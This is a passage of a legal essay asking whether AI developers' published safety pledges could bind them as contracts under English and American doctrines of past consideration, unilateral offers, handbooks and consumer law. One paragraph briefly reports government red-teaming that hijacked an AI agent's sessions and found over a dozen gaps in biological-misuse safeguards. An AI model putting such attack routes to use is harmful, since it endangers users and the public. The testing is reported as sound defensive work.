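Two years before *Roscorla*, the Court of Queen's Bench ruled against a more sympathetic claimant in *Eastwood v Kenyon* (1840). Eastwood was the executor of a man who had left a young daughter, Sarah, as his heir, and he acted as her guardian. He borrowed £140 to cover what he spent on her education and on some unfinished cottages she had inherited. When Sarah came of age, she promised to repay the loan and paid a year's interest on it. She then married Kenyon, who went through Eastwood's accounts and promised to pay the debt. Kenyon did not pay, and the court held that he did not have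 to, because Eastwood had conferred the benefit voluntarily and before the promise.

For some decades before this, judges influenced by Lord Mansfield had been willing to treat a moral obligation as consideration. Lord Denman rejected that idea in *Eastwood* because making a promise creates a moral obligation to keep it, so if moral obligations were enough, no promise would need consideration. His reasoning also defeats the simplest argument against Larkfield, that the company was morally bound to repay the public institute that had helped it.

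Describing finished work as if it were still to be done does not avoid the rule. Marjorie McArdle spent £488 improving a house that her husband and his siblings were to inherit after their mother's death, according to PastPaperHero's *Re McArdle*, a summary for law students. When the work was finished, all five siblings signed a document promising to repay her from the estate. They wrote that the payment was in consideration of her "carrying out" the improvements, as if she had yet to start. In *Re McArdle* (1951), the Court of Appeal held that the promise was not binding because the work had already been done. A developer could likewise write "in return for testing our models" in a pledge, but if the testing was already over, a judge would still have to consider whether an exception applied.

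### Services done on request

The exception goes back at least to *Lampleigh v Brathwait* (1615). Brathwait had killed a man and asked Lampleigh to try to get him a pardon from the king. Lampleigh succeeded, and Brathwait then promised him £100 but didn't pay. The judges agreed that "a meer voluntary curtesie" would not support a later promise, but held that this promise was binding because Lampleigh had acted at Brathwait's request.

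A request is not enough by itself, since people often ask friends for favours without expecting to pay. In *Re Casey's Patents* (1892), the Court of Appeal gave more weight to the expectation of payment. Two patent owners had employed Casey to manage their patents, and later signed a document giving him a one-third share "in consideration of your services", as quoted in LawTeacher's *Re Casey's Patents* (2021). Their side argued that the services were past and so could not count as payment for the share. Lord Justice Bowen answered that a service of this kind implies that someone will pay for it. A court can then treat a later promise to pay as evidence of what the parties had expected, or as the bargain that fixes the amount.

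On this reasoning, there was an exchange all along. If a householder calls out a plumber without asking the price, and they agree on £200 after the pipe is mended, the householder cannot refuse to pay on the ground that the repair came first. Both knew from the start that the repair was not a gift, and the later promise only set the price.

### The share swap in Pao On

Lord Scarman gave the modern statement of the exception in *Pao On and others v Lau Yiu Long and another* (1979), speaking for the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, then Hong Kong's final court of appeal. The facts are complicated, but they show how much an English-trained court may require before it enforces a promise based on earlier events.

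Pao On and his family owned a private company, Shing On, whose main asset was an unfinished 21-storey building. Lau Yiu Long and his brother Benjamin controlled Fu Chip, an investment company that had just gone public. On 27 February 1973, the Paos agreed to sell Shing On to Fu Chip for HK$10.5 million. Fu Chip would pay with 4.2 million new shares, which both sides agreed to value at HK$2.50 each.

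Lau worried that the Paos would sell their new shares quickly and push the price down, which would hurt him as the largest shareholder. At his request, the Paos promised Fu Chip that they would keep 60 per cent of the shares until the end of April 1974. In return, they wanted protection in case the price fell before they could sell. Lau therefore signed a second agreement on the same day, promising to buy back that 60 per cent at $2.50 a share by 30 April 1974.

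The buy-back protected the Paos if the share price fell, but it also obliged them to sell at $2.50 if the price rose. They had taken shares instead of cash because they expected a rise, and they had now given away most of the gain they would make from one. Mrs Pao was indignant when she realised this, and the family refused to complete the sale of Shing On unless Lau replaced the buy-back with a simple guarantee. Fu Chip could have sued them for breach of contract, but it had already announced the purchase, and Lau feared that investors would lose confidence if the deal fell through.

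He gave way, and on 4 May 1973 the parties cancelled the buy-back. The Lau brothers instead signed an indemnity, promising to make up the difference if the shares closed below $2.50 on the first trading day after 30 April 1974. The Paos completed the sale the same day. Neither side expected a serious fall, but the market slumped, and by the end of April 1974 the shares were worth 36 cents. The shortfall was $2.14 on each of 2,520,000 shares, or $5,392,800.

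The brothers refused to pay. The indemnity's stated consideration was the Paos "having at our request agreed to sell" their company, and the Paos had agreed to that in February, more than two months earlier. All four Hong Kong judges who heard the case thought this was past consideration and could not support the indemnity by itself. They disagreed about whether the Paos could rely on anything else, and the Hong Kong Court of Appeal found for the brothers by a majority.

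The Privy Council reversed that decision. Scarman said that an act done before a promise can be consideration for it if three conditions are met:

1. The promisor requested the act.
2. The parties understood that the act would earn a payment or some other benefit.
3. The payment or benefit would have been legally enforceable if the promisor had promised it in advance.

The facts satisfied each condition. Lau had asked for the restriction on selling. Everyone understood in February that the Paos would get protection against a fall in price in return for accepting it, which was why Lau signed the buy-back. If the brothers had guaranteed the share price in February in exchange for the restriction, that guarantee would have been an ordinary enforceable contract. When the parties cancelled the buy-back in May, they all knew that the Paos were still supposed to have some protection, and the indemnity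 supplied it.

Scarman warned that merely mentioning an earlier request in a document is not enough. Whether the parties expected a return depends on what their words meant in the circumstances.

He also noted that the consideration was not wholly in the past. In February the Paos had promised to keep the shares, and they still had to keep them for another year. That makes the case less helpful to someone whose only contribution was a service completed before the promise. Such a claimant would do better to rely on *Lampleigh* and *Re Casey's Patents*, where the work was done before the promise, and to cite *Pao On* for the conditions.

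### Duties owed to someone else

The Privy Council gave a second reason for its decision. Evidence from outside the document showed that the Paos had also promised the Lau brothers, in May, to carry out their contract with Fu Chip. The brothers argued that the Paos were already bound to do that. Scarman held that this did not matter, because the Paos had owed that duty to Fu Chip, not the brothers. A promise to perform an existing contract with a third party can be consideration, because the person who receives the promise gains a direct right to performance.

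In *Shadwell v Shadwell* (1860), an older case about a family promise, an uncle wrote to his nephew, who was already engaged, promising him £150 a year. An engagement was then a legally binding contract, so the nephew already had a legal duty to his fiancée to marry her. Two of the three judges nevertheless held that the marriage was consideration for the uncle's promise. The third reasonably doubted that the uncle had asked the nephew to marry.

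An outside laboratory could use this rule. Suppose that it has a contract with an insurer to test Larkfield's next model, and Larkfield tells it, "If you carry out those tests, we promise you that we will not release the model until you have approved the filter." The laboratory's work could be consideration for Larkfield's promise even though the insurer was already entitled to it. (A duty that the laboratory already owed to Larkfield itself would raise a different problem, which matters more in procurement.)

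Work that someone already had a public duty to do is harder to count as payment for a pledge. Scarman mentioned old cases in which courts refused to enforce a promise to pay a sheriff for doing his legal duty, and said that judges have usually looked for something beyond what the law required. If a statute required a government institute to test every new model, a developer could argue that it got nothing extra when the institute tested its model. An institute that tested by choice, or did more than the statute required, would not face that objection.

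The brothers also argued that the Paos had forced them into the indemnity. The Privy Council accepted that economic pressure can make a contract voidable, but only if it amounts to "a coercion of the will". Lau had taken legal advice, had not protested, and could have had Fu Chip sue instead. An executive who signed a safety pledge because a president or minister pressed for it would have trouble meeting that standard, at least if the company had legal advice and could have declined.

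### How much authority does Pao On have?

The Privy Council is not an English court, although many of the same judges sit in it and in the UK's highest court. In *Willers v Joyce and another* (2016), Lord Neuberger said that its decisions never bind English judges as ordinary precedents but normally carry great weight. An English court will usually follow one unless a binding decision conflicts with it. The Privy Council can now also direct English courts to treat one of its rulings on English law as binding, but it could not do so when it decided *Pao On* in 1979. *Pao On*'s non-binding status matters little, because the case builds on *Re Casey's Patents*, a decision of the English Court of Appeal, and lawyers treat Scarman's conditions as an accurate statement of English law.

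The decision has a higher status in Hong Kong. The Court of Final Appeal, which replaced the Privy Council there in 1997, has held that earlier Privy Council decisions on appeals from Hong Kong still bind the lower courts, though the Court of Final Appeal can depart from them.

Courts elsewhere have applied the conditions generously. In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Rainforest Trading Ltd and another v State Bank of India Singapore* (2012), a bank had lent a company called Baytech money in February 2007 to buy shares in Rainforest. In April, Rainforest handed over share certificates as security for the loan. When Baytech failed to repay, Rainforest tried to stop the bank from selling the shares by arguing that the loan was past consideration. Rainforest said it had never asked the bank to lend anything and had not dealt with it before April.

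The court was not persuaded. According to *Past Consideration or Unconnected Consideration?* (Goh and Yip, 2012), it inferred from the commercial background that Rainforest and its associated company had requested the loan, and that everyone had expected the bank to receive security. Letters sent in April, after the loan, supported the inference. The judges added that it would generally be hard to defeat a sensible commercial transaction just because the consideration came first.

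Goh and Yip argue that courts find a request so readily that the exception has become the norm. They think judges should ask whether the consideration was connected to the promise rather than which came first. Their account of the commercial cases is persuasive, but it would not necessarily help someone suing on a safety pledge. A court can infer that a bank lending millions expects something in return, because that is how banks work. AI developers have no comparable practice of making promises about future models to government scientists in return for their work.

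### What had developers received, and had they asked for it?

Testing is the most plausible past benefit. Whittaker's law firm briefing, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, describes work that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. The American centre found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could, in some conditions, let an attacker take remote control of a session and impersonate the user. When the centre combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, about half of its attempts succeeded. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The British institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, and Anthropic changed the design of its own safeguards after both bodies attacked them. A private security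 firm would have charged a good deal for this work.

It is less certain that the companies requested the work, as *Pao On* requires. Whittaker calls the collaborations voluntary and reports that the companies supplied models, documents and internal tools. Allowing someone to test a product is not quite the same as asking them to. But a company that hands over its unreleased safeguards and keeps sending improved versions for further attack acts very much as if it wants the service, and a judge who followed the Singapore approach could infer a request from that.

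Other benefits are easier to classify. A developer that applied for time on a publicly funded supercomputer, or bid for a data-centre site on government land, plainly asked for that benefit. It also asked its staff to work for it, whether a recruiter approached them or the company advertised the job. But governments invited the companies to the AI summits they hosted, and accepting an invitation is not a request for the event. A developer that had lobbied a government to hold a summit would find it harder to deny that it had asked for one, though few hosts would say they had organised an international meeting as a service to one company.

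### Did both sides expect a safety promise in return?

Most claims would fail at this point. Whittaker quotes the British institute as saying that it wanted "to better equip governments with an understanding of AI's risks" and to help developers improve their security. Those are good reasons to test a model without expecting a promise from its developer. The institute also benefited at the time, because the companies gave it access that outsiders do not normally have. A developer could therefore argue that any exchange was testing for access, and that both sides had completed it before the pledge.

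The institute could have done the testing for a public purpose and still expected something in return. To show that it did, a claimant would need emails, minutes or a memorandum from before the testing that mentioned the expected return. An official's private hope that the developer would behave better afterwards would not be enough, because both sides must have understood that a return was due.

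When a developer receives computing power or land, the parties have usually already agreed what it will give in return, such as rent, a fee or a promise to publish its results. A safety pledge made a year later adds to a finished bargain, like the assurance about the horse in *Roscorla*, so the computing power or land cannot support it. Employees' past work cannot support a pledge either, unless someone told them when they joined that a safety promise was part of the package.

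Summit hosts may have a slightly better argument on this point than on the request. A government that invites companies to a safety summit often expects them to sign something, and the companies know it. But if both sides expected a voluntary statement, the host can claim to have received only that in return.

A safety pledge probably counts as a "benefit" to the institute, though a developer might also object that only the public would gain from it. Scarman did not limit the reward to money, and a person can pay for a promise that benefits someone else, as when a parent pays a school to teach a child. A public body set up to reduce the risks of AI has an obvious interest in a promise to reduce them. But the reported cases concern payments, shares and financial guarantees, so the question remains open.

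### Would the promise have been enforceable in advance?

The requirement that the reward would have been enforceable if promised in advance has had little practical effect so far. Neyers (2023), in *Pao On test, step 3*, a message to an email list of law professors, said he had never come across a case that failed this requirement and asked whether anyone knew of one. That is not surprising, because when the reward is money, a person could nearly always have validly promised it beforehand.

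A safety pledge could be the first kind of promise for which this requirement regularly matters. A judge would have to ask whether the pledge would have been a contract if the developer had made it before the testing and in exchange for it. The testing would then count as payment, but the promise would still need sufficiently certain terms and an intention to be legally bound. Larkfield's sentence is certain enough, but a pledge that was vague, or that the developer could rewrite whenever it liked, would not have been binding even if made before the testing.

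The Seoul commitments would face this difficulty even if a government proved that it had done the signatories a service at their request and expected a pledge in return. If the signatories had made the same commitments before the service, those commitments would still have been voluntary.

A developer's lawyers would certainly raise an older, narrower view of the exception. Bowen spoke of a later promise that fixes the amount of a reasonable payment, and Lord Denman thought that past consideration could support only a promise the law would imply anyway. A court can work out a reasonable fee for six weeks of testing, but not a reasonable promise about biological risk. *Pao On* helps the claimant because the reward in that case was a particular form of financial protection, not a fee. But the parties had agreed in February on roughly what the protection would be. A claimant relying on a past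 service should therefore be able to show that both sides had a fairly specific safety promise in mind, not just "something in return".

### Two versions of Larkfield's pledge

Suppose that in October, three months before publishing its framework, Larkfield writes to a government testing institute in London, asking it to test Larkfield's newest model for biological risk. "We have no budget for this," Larkfield writes, "but in return we will give you a legally binding promise not to release models above an agreed score without a filter that an outside laboratory has approved. We can settle the score when we have your results." The institute replies that it will do the work on that basis and that English law should apply. Its scientists spend six weeks on the tests. In January Larkfield writes again: "In return for your tests, we promise you that we will not release any model that scores above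 50 without an approved filter."

The January promise should be binding under *Pao On*. Larkfield requested the tests, both sides understood what the institute would get for them, and the promise would have been enforceable if Larkfield had made it in October in exchange for the work. The October letters left the score open, so they might have been too incomplete for the institute to enforce by themselves, but the January letter supplied the number, much as the later document in *Re Casey's Patents* fixed Casey's share. Larkfield therefore breaks a contract with the institute when it releases a model that scored 70.

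Suppose instead that the institute writes first and asks for access, because ministers want to know how dangerous the newest models are. Larkfield agrees, and neither side mentions anything in return. The tests reveal a serious flaw, Larkfield fixes it, and its chief executive is grateful. In January she sends the institute a signed letter that makes the same promise "in recognition of the tests you carried out for us in November".

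The promise is as clear as before, and the institute did the same work. But Larkfield did not ask for the tests, or at most agreed to them, and neither side expected a promise in return. In English law the letter is only an expression of thanks, so the institute, like Eastwood, cannot enforce the promise.

Most real pledges would be harder to enforce than this letter of thanks, because developers publish them to everyone. Even if the October letters existed, it would not be clear that Larkfield's website framework was the promise it owed the institute. A claimant would need evidence that it was, such as an email in which Larkfield told the institute so.

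Offering something new would be simpler for the institute. If it had agreed in January to test Larkfield's next model as well, in exchange for the promise, those future tests would be ordinary consideration and the institute would not need to rely on *Pao On*.

### American law on past benefits

American courts start from the same rule, and its best-known illustration, *Mills v Wyman* (1825), is as harsh as *Eastwood*. Levi Wyman fell ill on his way home from a sea voyage, and Daniel Mills, a stranger, took him in and nursed him for about two weeks. Levi's father then wrote to Mills promising to pay his expenses, but later refused. The highest court of Massachusetts held that a moral obligation was not enough to bind the father, who had not asked for the care and had no legal duty to support his adult son.

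An Alabama court took a different view in *Webb v McGowin* (1935). Joe Webb was dropping blocks of wood from the upper floor of a lumber mill. As he was about to let go of one weighing about 75 pounds, he saw J. Greeley McGowin standing underneath. The only way to turn the block aside was to fall with it. Webb did so, which saved McGowin but left Webb disabled for life. McGowin promised to pay him $15 every two weeks for the rest of Webb's life, and did so for more than eight years. After McGowin died, his executors stopped the payments. The court held that the promise was binding because McGowin had received a material benefit, and it treated his later promise as equivalent to having asked for Webb's help beforehand.

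The two cases are hard to reconcile completely, although McGowin was rescued himself, whereas Wyman's father benefited only indirectly. Section 86 of the Restatement is an attempt to distinguish them. Under it, a promise made "in recognition of a benefit previously received" is binding to the extent necessary to prevent injustice, even if the promisor did not ask for the benefit. The promise is not binding if the promisee meant the benefit as a gift, or if the promisor was not unjustly enriched for some other reason. It is also not binding to the extent that its value is out of proportion to the benefit. Courts have used the section sparingly.

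Larkfield's grateful letter fits the opening words of section 86 almost exactly, since the company wrote it in recognition of a benefit it had received. The exclusions are more of a problem, because the institute tested the model for public purposes and did not expect payment. A judge might well treat the work as a gift, or at least find nothing unjust in Larkfield's keeping the benefit. The promise may also be worth far more than the benefit that prompted it, as it would be if the tests would have cost $300,000 and holding back a model would cost Larkfield $50 million. A court can easily reduce a promise of money to a fair amount, but it is not clear how it would reduce a promise not to release something.

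California law would probably govern Larkfield's pledge. Under section 1606 of the state's Civil Code, a moral obligation can be good consideration for a promise if it arises from a benefit to the promisor or a loss to the promisee, but only to the extent of the obligation. In *Desny v Wilder* (1956), a dispute over an idea for a film, the California Supreme Court accepted that someone who discloses an idea can enforce an express promise to pay for it, even if the promise was made afterwards.

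The institute could therefore argue that Larkfield owed it a moral debt for the tests and acknowledged that debt in the letter. Larkfield would answer that any moral debt was for the value of six weeks' work, and that a lasting restriction on its business does not match that value. The section's text favours Larkfield. It might support a claim for the reasonable cost of the tests more readily than an order to keep the model off the market.

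New York's statute is the most favorable to the promisee. Under section 5-1105 of the General Obligations Law, a court may not refuse to enforce a written promise merely because the consideration is past, provided that the promisor or its agent signed the writing and the writing states the consideration. The claimant must prove that the consideration was given, and it must be something that would have been valid but for its timing. The statute does not require the promise to be in proportion to the benefit. New York courts require the writing to describe the past consideration clearly, and have refused to let claimants supplement a vague description with other evidence.

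If New York law governed the grateful letter, the institute would have a serious argument, because the chief executive signed the letter and it identifies the tests and the month they took place. Larkfield's best reply would be that the tests were never consideration, because it had not sought them in exchange for anything, so their timing was not the only defect. The institute would say that this reading would give the statute little effect, since promises for requested and expected services were often enforceable without it.

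The statute would be much less useful to a claimant relying on a public pledge. A framework on a website is seldom signed and seldom mentions anything the company received. The 2026 accord is signed, but its published extracts do not state any past benefit for which the companies made their promises.

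## Could a published framework be an offer that customers or employees accept?

Nobody had given Larkfield anything for its pledge when it published the framework, but a claimant could argue that the framework was an offer to the world, which people later accepted by acting on it, for example by buying access to Larkfield's model or staying in a job there. Their money or work would be the consideration, and because it came after the promise, the rule against past consideration would not apply. This would be a unilateral contract, like the one formed when someone returns a lost dog for an advertised reward.

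### The smoke ball case

The classic English example is *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893). The company sold a device that people sniffed to ward off influenza. It advertised a reward of £100 for anyone who caught the disease after using the ball three times a day for two weeks, and added that it had deposited £1,000 with the Alliance Bank, "shewing our sincerity in the matter". Louisa Carlill used the ball as directed, caught influenza and claimed the £100. The company refused to pay, but the Court of Appeal rejected all its defences.

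An AI developer would want to use several of the same defences. The company called its advertisement "a mere puff", meaning sales talk that nobody should take literally. Lord Justice Lindley replied that the company's only reason to mention the deposit was to show that it meant what it said. The company also argued that nobody can make a contract with the whole world. Lord Justice Bowen answered that it had made an *offer* to the whole world, but a contract only with people who met the condition "on the faith of the advertisement". Carlill had never told the company she was accepting, but she did not need to, just as people who look for a lost dog do not need to write first to the owner offering a reward.

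The company's claim that its promise was only "in honour" resembles President Trump's description of the 2026 accord as "morally binding". Lord Justice A. L. Smith said he did not understand what such a promise could be, other than one without consideration. His remark predates *Rose and Frank*, where the House of Lords gave effect to an express honour clause.

The advertisement was also vague, because it set no time limit for catching the disease. Lindley thought it covered a reasonable time after use, and that a court could work out how long by asking a chemist what was in the ball and a doctor how long its effect would last. A judge could similarly ask security engineers what "robust" protection of a model means.

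The judges found consideration in the trouble Carlill had taken and in the extra sales the company could expect. Lindley observed that the company would profit if the public had "confidence enough to use" the ball. AI developers want public confidence too, but in *Carlill* Bowen found "a request to use involved in the offer", and the company promised money to those who complied. Larkfield did not ask its readers to do anything or promise them anything in return.

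Larkfield could have written a pledge much closer to the advertisement: "Subscribe this year, and if we release a model scoring above 50 without an approved filter, we will refund your fees. We have placed $5 million with a bank for this purpose." A subscriber could then sue for the refund much as Carlill did. The deposit would be useful evidence but not essential, since courts had enforced advertised rewards without one before *Carlill*.

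A published notice can be an offer even if it reads more like an explanation than an advertisement. In *Bowerman v ABTA* (1996), a British travel trade association displayed a notice describing how it protected customers when a tour operator failed. A school party booked a skiing holiday with a member firm that then collapsed, and the association refused to refund part of the cost. The Court of Appeal held by a majority that the notice was an offer, which customers accepted by booking with a member. Much of the notice was in the present tense, like OpenAI's "We do not deploy". But the association told customers what would happen to their money, whereas a safety framework is mainly about the developer's own models.

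### Employees who stay in their jobs

Several American courts have treated a staff handbook as an offer that employees accept by continuing to work. In *Pine River State Bank v. Mettille* (1983), a bank gave its staff a handbook some months after hiring Richard Mettille, a loan officer whose job either side could end at any time. The handbook set out a series of reprimands for misconduct and allowed dismissal only if the employee did not improve. In 1979 the bank found serious errors in its loan files, held Mettille responsible for nearly all of them, and fired him without following those steps. A jury awarded him $27,675, and the Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld the verdict.

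The court applied ordinary contract rules. An employer makes an offer when it communicates definite terms to its staff. An employee who knows of the terms and stays, although free to leave, accepts the offer and provides the consideration. The bank's president testified that he had never meant the handbook to be part of anyone's contract, but the court looked at how the bank's words and conduct appeared to others.

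The judges considered the handbook's "Job Security" section, in which the bank praised the stability of work in banking, only "a general statement of policy". But they found the "Disciplinary Policy" section definite enough to be an offer, because the bank had written that "the following procedure will apply" and listed the steps.

New Jersey's highest court was more generous to employees in *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche, Inc.* (1985). A drug company had fired an engineer without following the procedures in its personnel manual, which it said merely expressed its "philosophy". The court held that judges should read such a manual according to employees' reasonable expectations and presume that employees relied on it. It observed that when superiors call something company policy, "they mean business". An employer can avoid being bound with a clear and prominent disclaimer, but a general one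 may not be enough. In 2021, the Minnesota Supreme Court declined to rule that general wording in a handbook's introduction overrode a detailed policy on paying out unused leave, according to Faegre Drinker's *Minnesota Supreme Court Rules That Handbook Policies Can Be Contractual Notwithstanding Disclaimer*.

Suppose an engineer at Larkfield reads the January framework, turns down a job at a rival company and stays. Larkfield's sentence is at least as definite as the bank's list of reprimands, and her continued work could be given in exchange for that promise as well as for her salary. She would have a better case if Larkfield had also sent the framework to its staff, because the Minnesota court had refused in an earlier case to enforce a rule that appeared only in a copy kept for supervisors.

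Her main difficulty is that an engineer's terms of employment do not ordinarily cover whether Larkfield releases a model without a filter. The handbook cases concern dismissal, leave, severance pay and other terms between an employer and its workers. *Woolley* was about benefits that are "an incident of the employment", and the court stressed how much workers depend on job security.

She could reply that some people do choose an AI company for its safety practices. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates and that "many joined because we were known for some responsible or positive practice X". This is evidence that a developer may knowingly gain staff through its safety record. But a company known for careful testing has not necessarily promised recruits that it will keep testing in return for their work.

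Some promises in a safety framework concern employment. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it would protect staff from retaliation if they report breaches of the policy, and that it would not impose non-disparagement terms that could stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. It introduced both measures with "We commit to". If Anthropic punished an engineer for reporting a breach, *Pine River* would support her claim much more directly than it would support a claim to stop the company from releasing a model. The company would probably answer that it calls the whole policy voluntary, but that disclaimer is less explicit than the one the New Jersey court described.

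The answer also depends on the jurisdiction. In California, an employer's policy can become part of the employment contract, and whether employees reasonably understood it that way is a question of fact. The *Woolley* judges listed a 1982 Delaware decision among those that had refused to enforce handbooks. English judges ask whether a passage is suitable as a contractual term. In *Keeley v Fosroc* (2006), the Court of Appeal enforced a handbook's promise of enhanced redundancy pay. A statement about which products the company will sell is a much less natural term of employment.

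### Customers who buy access

For customers, the closest American comparison is the privacy policy, which companies also post on their websites and few people read. After 11 September 2001, NASA asked Northwest Airlines for three months of passenger data for airline security research, and the airline supplied it. Passengers sued, relying on the privacy policy on the airline's website. In *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines Corporations* (2004), a federal court in North Dakota dismissed the case. According to Internet Library, which summarises cases on internet law, the judge held that "broad statements of company policy" did not create a contract. The passengers had also not alleged that they read the policy before providing their information, or that sharing the information had caused them any loss. A federal court in Minnesota reached the same result that year.

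Other courts have been more willing to find a contract. In 2005, a federal judge in New York accepted that JetBlue's privacy policy could have been part of its contract with passengers, who had sued over a similar transfer of data. The judge dismissed the claim, however, because the passengers had not shown a loss that contract law would compensate.

Legal scholars disagree about whether courts generally treat privacy policies as contracts. Oren Bar-Gill, Omri Ben-Shahar and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, who were helping to draft an American Law Institute restatement of consumer contract law, counted court decisions and concluded in *Searching for the Common Law* (2017) that most courts did. Gregory Klass tried to reproduce their result in *Empiricism and Privacy Policies in the Restatement of Consumer Contract Law* (2019) and found much weaker support for it. For example, a court that assumes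 a policy is a contract because neither side disputes it has not decided the question. Klass's objection is a good reason not to rely on the count as evidence of a settled rule.

Even a favourable rule on privacy policies would only partly help Larkfield's customers. A privacy policy describes what a company will do with information that customers are about to hand over, so it is easy to see as part of the deal. A pledge not to release a different model without a filter is harder to see that way, because a hospital that pays Larkfield to summarise medical records gets the same summaries whether or not the company keeps the pledge. A pledge about the hospital's own service, such as a promise to keep a filter running on the model the hospital uses, would be closer to a privacy policy.

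A company can also rule out the argument in advance. FBT Gibbons' *Do We Have a Contract?* describes a case that Delta Air Lines won because its privacy policy expressly stated that it did not create a contract. Business agreements often do the same with an entire-agreement clause, which states that the signed document contains everything the parties have agreed. If the hospital's agreement has such a clause, a court would probably not let the hospital add a promise from Larkfield's website.

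Individual consumers in the United Kingdom may have a better argument under section 50 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015. In a contract for services, the Act treats anything the trader said or wrote to the consumer about itself or the service as a term, if the consumer took it into account when deciding to buy. Someone who subscribed to Larkfield's chatbot because of the January pledge would therefore not need to show that the framework was an offer. But Larkfield could argue that a page published to everyone was not written "to the consumer", or that the chatbot is digital content, to which different sections apply. It could also rely on any qualification published with the pledge. No court appears to have applied section 50 to a safety framework.

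### Promises, intentions and descriptions

Whoever the claimant is, a judge would have to decide what the developer's words meant to a reasonable reader. In a promise, the developer commits to future conduct. In a statement of intention, it says what it plans to do, and in a description, it says what it does now. People often use the same verbs for all three, so a judge would also consider context.

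*Kleinwort Benson*, in which a parent company's statement of its policy was not a promise about the future, also shows how context can count against a claimant. The trial judge enforced the parent's letter, but the Court of Appeal reversed him. According to swarb.co.uk's summary of *Kleinwort Benson Ltd v Malaysia Mining Corporation*, Lord Justice Ralph Gibson accepted that a court could give effect to a document's words even if the document was called a comfort letter. But both sides in this case knew that such a letter could offer reassurance without legal liability.

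The decision was controversial. In *Banque Brussels Lambert v Australian National Industries* (1989), an Australian judge, Andrew Rogers, declined to follow its approach and enforced a comfort letter, reasoning that serious assurances given to win a loan should have legal force. *Reflections on Letters of Comfort* (1991), an article in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, says such disputes arise mainly because business people fail to agree on what kind of letter they are exchanging. Readers of a safety framework never negotiate its wording, so they cannot point to hard bargaining as the lender in the Australian case could.

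Anthropic's February 2026 policy and the Seoul text that AGORA reproduces each contain several kinds of statement. The table gives the most likely reading of some phrases from each, and of OpenAI's central rule on models it rates as High.

| Words | Source | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Anthropic | Promise of a definite act |
| "We will work toward a practice of seeking" outside review | Anthropic | At most, a promise to try |
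| "We expect to continuously meet the criteria" | Anthropic | Intention; the company adds that it cannot give guarantees |
| "not hard commitments" | Anthropic, on its safety goals | Express denial of a promise |
| "We do not deploy" | OpenAI | Description of a current rule, though perhaps also a promise |
| "commit not to develop or deploy" | Seoul text, in AGORA | Promise, under a heading that calls it voluntary |
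| "may evolve in the future" | Seoul text, in AGORA | Reservation of a right to change approach |

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 mostly describes a procedure. The company releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels only after an internal governance body approves the safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. This reads more like a description of how the company makes decisions than a promise to outsiders. Even if it were a promise, the body's approval would be enough to fulfill it.

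Many promises in these documents depend on the developer's own judgment, but that does not necessarily make them illusory. In *Mattei v Hopper* (1958), a buyer agreed to purchase land for a shopping centre only if he obtained leases that satisfied him. The California Supreme Court held that his promise was not illusory because he had to judge the leases in good faith. English courts likewise expect a party with a contractual discretion to use it honestly and rationally. A developer that promised to hold back a model until it was satisfied with the safeguards could not simply declare itself satisfied if its own scientists unanimously said the safeguards did not work. But a claimant would find it hard to prove bad faith when experts disagree, as they often do about AI risks.

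The words "will" and "commit" are some evidence of a promise, but they do not show that the developer meant to be legally liable for breaking it, or to whom it would be liable. Public companies and governments often use "commitment" for political or ethical undertakings.

### How Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause

Anthropic's framework once included a much stronger promise. In the first version, published in September 2023, the company wrote "we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or to hold back new ones, if it could not follow the safety procedures for the level its models had reached. It later called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

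That promise had exceptions from the beginning. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a broader exception, under which the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the same capability thresholds without equivalent protections.

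In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general pledge to pause, though it still promises to delay in two situations that depend on what its competitors do. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations alone. It kept its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) described the goals in its new safety roadmap as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

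The company gave several reasons. If it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The thresholds had also proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but the results did not show whether the danger was high. It also said that governments had acted slowly, and that some of the protections it might need at higher levels were beyond any one company, since the research organisation RAND had found that defending models against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

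Critics accepted some of these reasons but said Anthropic had still broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argued that people had relied on the promises and that the company now offered "only statements of intent". He quoted Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, who had earlier told a sceptic that the conditions under which the company "commits to pausing" were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic quoted there, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka acknowledged that the policy had always allowed for revision, and thought it was right to abandon an unworkable version.

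Williams and Freund were alarmed by the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to maintain a promise it would not keep, and they valued the new risk reports. They still worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own pledges.

The employees' remarks could help in court because they suggest that informed readers took the pledge seriously, which would make the pledge harder to dismiss as puffery. But a reader can take a promise seriously without thinking it legally enforceable, and a remark in an online argument does not ordinarily turn a company's policy into a contract. Such a remark may be more useful in a claim based on reliance.

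Anthropic had released three more versions of the policy by the end of May 2026, according to its page of updates. In version 3.1, the company clarified that it remained free to pause development even when the policy did not require it. In version 3.2, it gave more control over outside reviews to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it set up to help oversee the company. In version 3.3, it revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. That November, Amodei announced a delay in training the next model and presented it as voluntary rather than required by the policy.

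### Can a developer promise something and keep the right to change it?

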